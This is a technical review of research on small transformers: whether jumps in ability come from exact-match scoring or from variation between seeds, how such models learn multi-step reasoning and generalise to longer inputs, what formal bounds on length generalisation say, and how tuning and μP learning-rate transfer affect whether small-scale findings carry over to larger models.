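Real texts do not combine skills at random. A story about a lost toy is likely to involve a sad child and a search, but not long division. A model could lower its loss by improving on common combinations and still fail on rare ones. The experiments on English questions give reason for caution, because models that had mastered the familiar kinds of sentence followed different rules on new ones. The theory makes competence on new combinations plausible, but it relies heavily on the assumption that skills are mixed at random.

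In the calculation, the error rate for each skill falls gradually, with no threshold, and only the success rate on long combinations of skills rises steeply. Critics of emergence make a very similar point about scoring.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps in large language models' abilities come from all-or-nothing measures. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of an exact match is $q^{10}$.

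| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |

The average number of correct tokens rises by less than a fifth, while the share of exact matches rises more than fivefold. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, only one answer in 1,000 would be fully correct, so a researcher counting exact matches would see almost no ability.

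Three-digit addition, the standard example, fits this explanation. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% at the three model sizes correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The second rise is larger than the first, but it also spans a 13-fold increase in model size, compared with a roughly twofold increase for the first. On a logarithmic scale of model size, per-digit accuracy rises quite steadily. Carrying links the real digits, so they are not independent, but the example provides little evidence of a threshold.

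Lubana and colleagues accept that scoring can mislead but give several reasons why it cannot be the whole explanation. One is that some continuous measures also change abruptly. In their experiment, the loss on free generation dropped suddenly when the model learned to match verbs with subjects and objects. They also object to the assumption that the loss on each token follows a smooth power law. The loss on a single token often departs from the power law that the average over many tokens follows, as Michaud and colleagues found in Pythia.

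Another objection is that a continuous measure can fail to reflect the skill being tested. For 10 + 11, the answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, which is off by 1. A digit-based measure therefore scores them equally, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. A smooth curve on such a measure doesn't show that the model is gradually learning to add.

Researchers usually plot model size or training time on a logarithmic axis, which compresses the larger values and can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. Hong and Hong (2025) therefore looked for a transition on a linear axis in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Early in training, the model began to produce real words instead of fragments. Several statistics of its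 output changed together at that point, including average word length and the numbers of correct and incorrect words, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

This addresses the objection about axes, but not the one about scoring. A word counts as correct only if all its letters are right, so per-letter accuracies of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 would give success rates of 33%, 59% and 77% on a five-letter word. Schaeffer and colleagues would expect whole-word accuracy to change suddenly under this scoring even when the loss changes smoothly, so the result is weak evidence for an abrupt change inside the model.

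### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Most studies of scale train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers and found that the results often split into two groups. In one experiment, they trained 200 models at each of many sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed. All the models wrote the answer backwards and used hints about the position of each digit. At many of these sizes, some models did well when tested on 40-digit numbers and others did poorly, with few in between.

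Variation between training runs can create an apparent threshold. Suppose every run scores either 0 or 100%, and the chance of scoring 100% is 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% at four increasing model sizes. The average score rises by 15 points at each step, but the most common score is 0 at the two smaller sizes and 100% at the two larger ones. Someone who trains one model per size may well see a jump, and another person doing the same may see it at a different size. Zhao and colleagues found both abrupt and nearly straight curves in their data, depending on the seed.

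The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. Six-layer models also split on simple English questions, depending on the seed. Most followed the structural rule and some followed the word-order rule. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently.

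To test larger models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They trained 80 versions on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the versions scored close to zero. At 10%, some still scored close to zero, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. The loss on the questions also split into groups, but the ordinary training loss did not.

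This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The versions also shared most of their parameters at the start, so they were not independent training runs. The experiments on addition and grammar are better evidence that chance can determine whether a small model learns a general rule.

### Which jumps survive?

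These results undermine many claims about a critical model size. A jump that appears only when answers are scored by exact match, as in three-digit addition, may reflect steady progress on each token, and one based on a single run per size may reflect a gradual change in the probability of success. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues' own analysis left unexplained 8% of the tasks with the clearest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Even for these tasks, establishing a threshold would require repeated runs.

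Some size thresholds seem real. In the addition experiments, one-layer models never handled numbers longer than those in their training data, however wide the models were, though they were perfect at the trained lengths. At the width tested, successful runs first appeared with three layers. This was an abrupt change in what models could learn, but most runs succeeded only at a larger size, so a single run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

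The evidence for jumps during training is stronger. In Lubana and colleagues' experiment, the early jump in matching verbs appears in both accuracy and loss. The later improvement on descriptive properties is a change of slope, with a small drop in loss. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia also appear in the probability of the right token. In one example from *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, a post about the same research, this probability reached about 0.6 in a very short interval.

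Measuring probability can also make a steady rise in the right token's score look like a jump. If the token has only one serious competitor and its score rises from 5 below the competitor's to 5 above, its probability rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, with most of the change near the middle. However, the transplanted attention patterns are separate evidence that something specific changed between the two saved copies.

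Krakauer and colleagues consider abruptness the wrong test. They point out that a computer program may work only after someone adds its last missing part, and nobody would call the resulting jump in performance emergence. Conversely, their example of fluid dynamics requires no jump. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- adding components produces a new organisation with a simpler description;
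- a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces one;
- the system uses a compressed internal representation;
- it develops a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities;
- it can use what it learned on one task to solve others.

By this standard, the modular addition network is a strong case, because a few waves describe how it computes every answer. This would still be true if its test accuracy had risen slowly. Lubana and colleagues' model is a less certain case. It learned general regularities that helped with several tasks, and the 2024 version of the paper reports that attention to the subject of descriptive sentences increased substantially after about 30,000 steps. That increase suggests where the model gets its information, but does not provide a compact internal description of the ten classes.

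## Multi-step reasoning in small transformers

Suppose a randomly ordered list of one-way links includes A to C, C to E and E to B, and the task is to find where the chain from A ends. A person can do this by following one link at a time. Whether a small transformer can do the same involves three questions. Can the architecture express the procedure, meaning that some setting of the parameters carries it out? Does gradient descent find such a setting? Does the trained model succeed on chains longer than those it trained on?

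A small transformer may be able to express a function but struggle to learn it. The transformers of Baherwani and colleagues, for example, could express the parity of 8 bits out of 16 but hardly learned it without help.

### Following a chain

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a version of the chain problem simple enough to prove results about. The input lists the links of two separate chains with $n$ points each, followed by a starting point. The model must name the end of the chain that contains this point.

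A transformer that must answer immediately has only as many rounds of attention as it has layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of layers, there is a chain length at which no parameter values bring accuracy close to 100%. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth grows slowly with input size.

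The task becomes much easier if the model is allowed to write down the points it passes, which is called chain of thought. A single attention layer is then enough. The model attends to the link that starts at the current point, writes the point at the other end, and repeats this until the chain ends.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then ask whether a model learns this procedure when training rewards only a correct final answer. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model generates its own intermediate points and gets no feedback on which of them were useful. It can earn the reward by direct traversal, but also by wandering back and forth within the right chain until it reaches the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training still leads to direct traversal, provided that enough training problems start near the end of a chain.

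A simplified calculation shows why the easy problems matter. Suppose that at each step the model moves forward, except that with probability $s$ it jumps to a random point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it starts $d$ steps from the end, its chance of a correct answer is

$$(1-s)^d + \tfrac12\left(1-(1-s)^d\right) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-s)^d.$$

With $s = 0.2$, lowering $s$ to 0.19 raises this chance by 0.8 percentage points when $d = 2$, by 0.16 when $d = 20$, and by 0.0006 when $d = 50$. Long chains therefore give the model almost no signal early in training, while short chains give a clear one. Because the same attention rule applies to every link, what the model learns on short chains also improves its performance on long ones.

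In the full theorem, the training time needed to make every step correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ grows at most in proportion to $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, where $c$ is the share of problems that start within a fixed distance of the end. If all problems start at least a fixed fraction of $n$ from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

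The proofs cover a single attention layer without softmax, in which training changes only the attention matrix. They also assume that the model starts with a slight bias towards forward steps, so they explain how training strengthens this bias, not how it first appears. Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed several of the other assumptions in experiments and saw the same behaviour. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, on systems of equations. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. It solved 96.2% when trained on an even mixture of difficulties 1 to 15, and 91.6% when trained on a mixture of only 1 to 10.

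Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues propose a barrier in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) that also comes from a lack of early signal. They consider the smallest number of tokens that, together with the overall count of each token, reveal anything useful about the answer. If this number is large, they argue, ordinary training cannot learn the task efficiently from scratch, even when the architecture can express a solution. Their proof requires extra assumptions, but the idea fits the parity experiments, where the number of 1s in the input determines the parity of all 32 bits but is nearly useless for predicting the parity of 16 of them. Written steps can get round the barrier if each step depends on few tokens, as in the chain problem, where each depends on only the current point and one link.

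### School arithmetic with new templates

The chain problem has only one kind of step. In 2024, Tian Ye, Zicheng Xu, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a small transformer could plan and carry out a longer calculation when the problem included many irrelevant facts. They generated word problems like those in school textbooks, but with all arithmetic modulo 23 so that large numbers would not cause extra errors.

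In one of their examples, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of these two numbers. Each film studio also has school daypacks, 12 more than the sum of its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios. How many backpacks does Central High have? The solution is:

- film studios at Central High: 17 + 13 = 7
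- school daypacks per film studio: 12 + 13 + 7 = 9
- backpacks per film studio: 9 + 13 = 22
- backpacks at Central High: 7 × 22 = 16

The sentences come in random order, and some describe another school that has nothing to do with the question. The problem doesn't state that daypacks are backpacks, so the model has to learn this from other problems. The training solutions contain only the necessary steps, in a workable order.

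To keep solutions seen in training out of the test, the researchers reduced each solution to a template. They replaced every number with 0, renamed the variables in order of appearance, and kept only the type of each quantity. A hash function assigned each template a number from 0 to 22. Templates with numbers below 17 went into training and the rest into the test, so the two sets shared no templates. The harder version of the dataset has at least 90 trillion templates for problems with 21 operations, far too many for a model with about 100 million parameters to store.

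The table shows accuracy for models trained on problems with up to 21 operations. A solution counted as correct only if all its steps were right.

| Model | 21 operations | 28 | 30 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 1,920 | 71.7% | 46.3% | 37.0% | 27.3% |
| 12 layers, width 768 | 99.5% | 96.0% | 91.0% | 84.3% |
| 20 layers, width 576 | 99.8% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 87.4% |

The 4-layer model has about twice as many parameters as either of the others. Depth therefore matters more than size here, even though the models write out their steps.

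To find the reason, the researchers cut a problem off at a chosen place, appended the name of a quantity, and trained a probe to extract a fact about that quantity from the last layer. They kept the network frozen except for a small adjustment to its input embeddings. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe predicted whether a quantity was needed for the answer with 99.6% accuracy on problems with 21 operations and 95.5% on those with 32. Other probes identified which quantities the model had already computed and which it could compute next. Probes on a randomly initialised network were clearly less accurate.

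In a 20-layer model, needed quantities close to the question in the chain of dependencies could be identified from early layers, while more distant ones could be identified only from later layers. The model seems to work backwards from the question layer by layer. The written solution runs forwards and leaves out this planning, so it has to happen within the layers, which would explain why shallow models struggle.

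Some of the model's errors support this interpretation. When the researchers kept a problem but asked about a different quantity, the model sometimes computed quantities it didn't need. In the harder dataset, with the question at the end, a probe applied before the solution began had wrongly marked 76% to 83% of these quantities as needed. If the probe were merely doing its own reasoning, there would be no reason to expect it to make the same mistakes as the model.

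The probes also detected dependencies among quantities irrelevant to the question, even when the question came first. Allen-Zhu and Li consider this a skill beyond what the training data require. A more modest explanation is that attention processes all sentences in parallel, so applying one rule to every quantity may be simpler than picking out the relevant ones.

### Combining two stored facts

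In the arithmetic problems, all the necessary numbers are in the text. Other problems require a model to combine facts stored in its parameters. For example, if it has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing an intermediate step.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained 8-layer transformers on invented facts of this kind. Each of 2,000 entities had 20 random relations to others, giving 40,000 facts. The training data contained every fact by itself, plus two-step conclusions drawn from only 95% of the facts, at a ratio of 7.2 conclusions to each of those facts. One test used new conclusions from the same 95%. The other used conclusions from the remaining 5%, which the model had seen only as single facts.

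The model fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on the first test had not exceeded 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as much training, its accuracy on that test was almost perfect, which is another case of grokking. The model never succeeded on the second test, even after 2 million steps.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced internal vectors with those from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed. In the trained model, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce the intermediate entity, in this case Michelle, by layer 5. The upper layers then look up the second fact. Because each layer has its own parameters, the upper layers cannot use facts stored in the lower ones and need a second copy. Training creates this copy only for facts that occur as the second step of some training example. The reserved facts never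 do, so the upper layers have no record of Michelle's birth year even when the lower layers have correctly identified her.

The same account helps explain the long delay. Storing every conclusion separately takes about 314,000 items, including the single facts, while storing every fact twice takes at most 80,000. Weight decay favours the smaller store, as in the circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking. With 18 conclusions per fact, the advantage is larger, and the model reached 96.7% on the first test before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping the ratio of conclusions to facts fixed made little difference, and Wang and colleagues conclude that this ratio matters more than the amount of data. This need not contradict the results on modular addition, where a larger training set also means more sums for each number.

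In a second task, the model learned the values of 20 attributes for each of 1,000 entities and had to compare two entities, for example by age. It again succeeded only after very long training, but this time it also succeeded with reserved facts. The lower layers can look up both ages at once and the upper layers only compare them, so the model needs only one copy of each fact.

Both tasks combine two facts, and a person would probably find them about equally hard. The transformer's results on them differ because of the order in which it has to retrieve the facts. Sharing parameters between layers would let the upper layers use the lower layers' copy of the facts, and Wang and colleagues found that a version of this improved results on the held-out two-step questions.

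### Expressing and generalising with a million parameters

Even smaller models can benefit from written steps. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained 4-layer models with about 1 million parameters on strings of nested brackets. Each string describes a tree, in which inner brackets are the descendants of outer ones. Take the string

`(([{}()]){()[][]})`

In the first task, the model has to give the path to the deepest bracket pair, choosing the rightmost if there is a tie. Here the answer is `( ( [ (`. In the second task, it has to find the largest group of siblings that contain no further brackets, which here is `( [ [`.

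Some models trained only on questions and answers. Others also trained on traces, which are sequences of progressively shorter strings. For the deepest path, each step removes the shallowest pair that contains nothing, starting from the left. In the example, the three small pairs on the right are removed first, then the curly brackets around them, then the empty curly pair on the left. This leaves `(([()]))`, whose opening brackets are the answer. In testing, the models had to write the trace themselves.

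Valle and Reid first trained models without traces on strings with 32 bracket pairs and a depth of exactly 16. On new strings of this kind, the models found the deepest path 99.8% of the time, so the network can express a solution for this depth and gradient descent can find it. But accuracy fell to 34.9% at other lengths and to zero at other depths.

In the main experiment, they trained on a range of depths or group sizes but held out some values. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the held-out values, averaged over ten random seeds.

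| Held-out values | Deepest path, no trace | With trace | Largest group, no trace | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.6 | 95.4 | 91.7 | 97.8 |
| Middle | 80.5 | 98.0 | 85.8 | 97.1 |
| Highest | 50.9 | 66.7 | 23.9 | 62.2 |
| Lowest | 39.6 | 21.6 | 43.9 | 41.0 |

With traces, the models are almost perfectly accurate on values held out from the middle of the range. Accuracy is much lower on values beyond the training range, although the largest gain from traces in the table comes when the highest group sizes are held out. For the lowest values, traces make the results worse because the correct traces have many more steps than any in training. Writing out the steps can therefore make a problem unfamiliar in length instead of structure.

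Valle and Reid also replaced the contents of the traces with dots to test whether the extra tokens alone were enough. With the middle depths held out, accuracy on the deepest path dropped from 98.0% to 4.3%. The contents clearly matter, but the experiment is a poor measure of how much, because a model without any trace reached 80.5%, so the dots themselves lowered accuracy.

More varied training data may not solve the problem of extrapolation. Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained a small cellular automaton to recognise arithmetic expressions. Adding more deeply nested examples improved its results on deeper expressions but worsened them on longer ones. Wei reports the same trade-off for a transformer of similar size.

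### Short programs and longer inputs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues looked for a rule that predicts which tasks extend easily to longer inputs.

In one counting task, the prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers could count almost perfectly through sequences of 100. It had seen all the individual numbers in training, so only the length was new.

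Zhou and colleagues explain this with RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. A program can apply a function to each position separately, or gather information from earlier positions as an attention head does. Programs cannot contain loops, and each line corresponds to at most one layer. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs on a task under three conditions: one transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution is a short RASP-L program, and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on those data.

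Counting qualifies. The program finds the two numbers in the prompt and compares the latest number written with the second. If they match, it stops. Otherwise, it writes the next number. None of these steps depends on the length of the sequence.

Parity does not seem to have a RASP-L program. A program could go through the bits and switch its answer at every 1, but this requires a loop. It could instead count the 1s, but it would then need a function that changes its answer with every additional 1, however many there are. A network can learn such a function for counts up to 32 without learning the right answer for 33. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists parity, ordinary addition and copying as tasks with no known RASP-L program, and transformers have trouble generalising to longer inputs on all three. Copying does generalise if no token occurs twice, probably because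 an induction head then has only one possible match.

The conjecture also suggests ways to help models handle longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues changed the format of the input and the written steps so that short programs could solve parity and addition, and models trained from scratch then generalised to longer inputs on both tasks. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* instead applies the same layers repeatedly, more times for longer problems, which provides the loop that a standard transformer lacks.

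### What researchers have proved about length

C-RASP, a related language with an exact definition, makes proofs possible. Its programs count how often something has occurred so far and compare the counts. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program for balanced brackets nested at most four deep, with $a$ for an opening bracket and $b$ for a closing one:

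$$0 \le \#a - \#b \le 4 \ \text{ at every position}, \qquad \#a = \#b \ \text{ at the end}.$$

It accepts $aabb$, where the number of $a$s minus the number of $b$s runs 1, 2, 1, 0, and rejects $abba$, where this difference falls to −1 at the third letter. One layer can compute the difference at each position, and a second can check that it never fell below zero.

According to Yang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on exactly those languages that have a C-RASP program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) explains that the guarantee concerns a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs, which eventually settle on one algorithm. The guarantee does not specify how long the training inputs must be for this to happen.

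Yang and colleagues asked whether anyone could calculate such a length. For example, one program might accept strings with more $a$'s than $b$'s, while another also accepts every string with at least 1,000 $a$'s. The shortest strings they classify differently have 1,000 of each letter, so training only on strings shorter than 2,000 letters cannot distinguish the two programs. In general, a learner given the maximum size of the program needs strings long enough to distinguish any two programs up to that size that accept different strings.

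They prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for C-RASP programs in general, even those that correspond to two layers. The proof treats the number of times each letter appears in a string as an unknown in an equation such as $x \cdot y = z$. For any system of such equations, one can write a program that accepts some string only if the system has a whole-number solution. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient length, one could decide whether a solution exists by trying all strings up to that length. But mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can decide this for every system.

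For fixed-precision transformers, which store numbers with a fixed number of bits, the required string length has a computable bound. Strings of length exponential in the size of the program are sufficient, and in the worst case some string of exponential length is necessary. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the bound to polynomial by measuring strings in compressed form, where a thousand repetitions of a letter take up little space. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) argues that C-RASP is too broad a class for useful bounds and concentrates on fixed precision, where experiments also find strong length generalisation.

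These worst-case bounds assume a learner that is given every string up to some length and must be certain to choose correctly. A learner biased towards short programs would choose the first of the two programs above without seeing a string of 2,000 letters, and it would usually be right. The impossibility result therefore means that there is no general way to calculate how much training would guarantee that a transformer extends a simple procedure, not that transformers cannot do so.

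### A procedure or a store of patterns?

Dziri and colleagues suggested in 2023 that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching them to similar ones from training and cannot learn systematic procedures. Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in larger language models, which did arithmetic using many narrow rules that each apply to certain inputs.

High accuracy on problems similar to those in training cannot show whether a model has learned a general procedure or stored solutions or narrow rules. A better test would withhold whole problem structures from training, then use larger problems than those in training, and finally change an intermediate result inside the network to see whether the answer changes as the procedure requires. A model that stored complete solutions should fail on new structures. A model that stored narrow rules might handle new structures but should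 fail on larger problems that its rules do not cover.

The school-arithmetic models pass the first part convincingly, because none of the test templates occurred in training. On larger problems the result is mixed. If the 12-layer model made errors at a constant rate per operation, its 99.5% accuracy at 21 operations would imply about 99.2% at 32, but its actual accuracy was 84.3%. The model has learned something more general than the solutions it was trained on, but its steps become less reliable on problems larger than those in training. The third part remains untested, because the researchers did not alter the planning information that their probes found.

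Wang and colleagues' comparison model generalises to new facts, and their interventions confirm that its answer depends on the intermediate values. In a harder version, they left the reserved entities' values out of the training data and included only some comparisons between these and other entities. The model still compared pairs of reserved entities with 99.3% accuracy, and the researchers could find most of the missing values inside it. But every question had the same form, so this doesn't show that the model could handle longer chains of inference.

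The model for two-step questions carries out both steps in order, but its accuracy on reserved facts is zero because the second fact is missing from the upper layers. The zero score is therefore not evidence that the model merely stored answers. The counting model passes the length test, but only at about twice the training length. The bracket models handle gaps within the range of their training data but not structures far outside it. Valle and Reid point out that nothing in the models' training favours a fully general solution over one that works only on the training range, unless the general one is also easier to learn.

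## Which small-scale results hold in larger models

Valle and Reid's bracket models have about 1 million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. The main argument for starting small is that small models take much less computation to train. Researchers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so the computation grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much computation as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million.

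The argument against relying on small models is that their findings have often failed to hold in larger ones. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The survey found that laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

### How much tuning a small model needs

Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning for much of this. Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of weight decay. In their main experiment, they trained transformers of seven sizes on educational web pages and drew seven hyperparameters at random for each run. To the best results at sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters, they fitted the law

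$$L(p,d) = E + \frac{A}{p^{a}} + \frac{B}{d^{b}},$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $d$ the number of training tokens and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. They then compared its predictions with the best results at 268 million parameters.

With 4 settings per size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one. A law appeared with 64 settings but predicted the larger model poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training also made the predictions much better, but the law was visible without it. The method of counting parameters made little difference.

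Small models need so many attempts because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings ended within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. At 134 million, 28.1% did. If the share of good settings is $f$, the chance of finding at least one in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-f)^k$:

| Settings tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 28% |
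| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |

Even these figures are generous, because they allow a tolerance of 0.1 bits per character. A token is usually several characters long, so this amounts to several tenths of a bit per token. Eldan and Li's eight-layer models of width 512 and 768 differed by only 0.03 bits per token, so comparing them requires settings much closer to the optimum. Near the optimum, the share of settings whose loss is within $\delta$ of the best is roughly proportional to $\delta^{\gamma/2}$, where $\gamma$ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. The local learning coefficient describes the volume of good parameter values in the same way. If $\gamma$ is 4, a tolerance ten times stricter leaves a hundredth as many settings, but if $\gamma$ is 1, it leaves about a third. Lourie and colleagues estimate that $\gamma$ falls to about 1 as models grow.

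A small experiment with one setting can show that a network is able to learn something, but it is much weaker evidence that a network cannot, or that one design is better than another. In Tian's experiments on modular addition, for example, the same kind of network generalised with a small learning rate and memorised with a large one.

### Why extrapolation magnifies errors

Lourie and colleagues also fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws nearly matched at those sizes but diverged at larger sizes, because the fitted values of the irreducible loss $E$ varied widely.

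A made-up example shows how this happens. If the data grow in proportion to the model, the law depends on size alone. Let $x$ be the number of parameters divided by 4.2 million, and compare

$$L_1 = 1.0 + 0.5\,x^{-0.3}, \qquad L_2 = 0.8 + 0.7\,x^{-0.194}.$$

Between 4 million and 34 million parameters, the two curves differ by at most about 0.006 bits per character, a gap that random variation could easily hide. The difference grows to 0.03 at 268 million parameters, 0.12 at 69 billion, and eventually 0.2. For small models, most of the decline in loss is yet to come, so their results give little information about where it will end.

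This uncertainty affected a comparison of two transformer designs that differ in where they put normalisation layers, which rescale vectors to a standard size. The original design puts them after each attention or feed-forward layer, and most later designs put them before. Lourie and colleagues tried between 128 and 512 settings for each design at each of three sizes, up to 134 million parameters. When they let $E$ differ between the designs, the extrapolated curves showed the older design overtaking the newer one at sizes beyond those tested, but when they assumed the same $E$ for both, the newer design stayed ahead. They prefer the newer design because it did better at the sizes they measured and was easier to tune, but the extrapolated curves alone could not show which design is better at larger sizes.

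The method also applies only when the training data stay the same, because it relies on earlier findings that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they were trained on the same data. Most of the experiments on stories, grammars and sums simplify the data as well as the model, so their results could fail to carry over to ordinary text even with perfect tuning.

### Why large networks may be easier to describe

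Simon and colleagues expect a theory of learning to work best for large networks. Their case for a "mechanics" of learning rests on five lines of research:

- Some simplified networks, such as deep linear networks, have exact solutions.
- Networks become simpler to analyse when their width or depth goes to infinity.
- Simple empirical laws describe overall quantities such as the loss.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training.
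- Different networks often learn similar things. For example, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

One empirical law is that when every step uses the whole training set, the curvature of the loss typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays near that value. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the curvature is measured in the direction where the loss curves most. On a quadratic bowl with curvature $s$, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta s$, so with a learning rate of 0.01, a curvature above 200 would make the steps overshoot by more and more. In a real network, the resulting oscillations move the parameters towards regions with less curvature. The law is precise, and theorists can explain why the curvature stops rising, but not yet, quantitatively, why it rises in realistic networks.

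The argument from infinite limits rests on an analogy with gases. Physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many molecules, yet it describes the air in a bottle well because individual molecules hardly affect the pressure. Similarly, a theory of a very wide layer can describe the distribution of its neurons without tracking each one. If the neurons varied independently, the random error in the average of $n$ neurons would be about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the variation between them, which is 12.5% for 64 neurons and 1.6% for 4,096. Many theorists therefore treat real networks as noisy approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this view the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that it is unproven. A general benefit of finite size that researchers could not obtain in any other way would refute it.

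Proponents of a theory of average behaviour accept that it will fail in many small or handcrafted cases, because they want a simple account of realistic networks. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, for example, small transformers mostly either succeeded or failed, so such a theory would predict a middling score that hardly any run achieved.

This is a good reason not to expect universal laws from a handful of small runs, but it is a weaker objection to studying mechanisms in small models. The circular code for modular addition is easy to identify because the task is exact and the network has few parts. Finding out whether large networks use anything similar requires separate experiments.

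### A learning rate that carries over to wider networks

The infinite-width approach has already produced a rule that researchers use to train large models. Consider one output of a layer,

$$y = \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c x_c,$$

where $C$ is the width and each input $x_c$ is about 1 in size. The initial weights are random, so the terms partly cancel, and weights of about $1/\sqrt{C}$ keep $y$ near 1. The first updates do not cancel, because each weight changes in a direction that depends on its own input, and all $C$ changes push $y$ the same way. With Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, each weight changes by roughly $\eta$ per step, so $y$ changes by about $C\eta$. A learning rate of 0.0004 changes $y$ by about 0.1 at width 256 but by 1.6 at width 4,096. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the change back to 0.1.

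The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, includes this correction. For hidden layers, *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives an initial variance of $1/C$ and a learning rate proportional to $1/C$. A researcher can then tune a base learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. Simon and colleagues show a test on WikiText-2, adapted from a 2022 study by Greg Yang and colleagues. The best learning rate fell as the transformers became wider under the standard rules, but stayed nearly constant under μP.

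*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that under μP the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant as width grows, whereas under the standard rules it shifts towards zero. According to the hybrid-architecture paper, the first formal proof of such transfer was for linear networks, so the mathematics does not yet cover transformers with attention.

Later tests found exceptions. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks, *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that the best learning rate rose slightly with width. Training runs also differ in more than width. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) trained models of width 256 for 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps, and longer runs worked best with smaller learning rates.

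A more serious challenge concerns why μP works. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested it on Llama-type models with up to 1 billion parameters. They write the relative change in a layer's output as

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = r\,\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|},$$

where $r$ measures how much better the update lines up with the inputs than the existing weights do. μP assumes that $r$ grows with $\sqrt{C}$, because updates add up while random weights cancel. This was true at the start of training, but $r$ soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. From then on, networks of different widths needed the same relative change in their weights.

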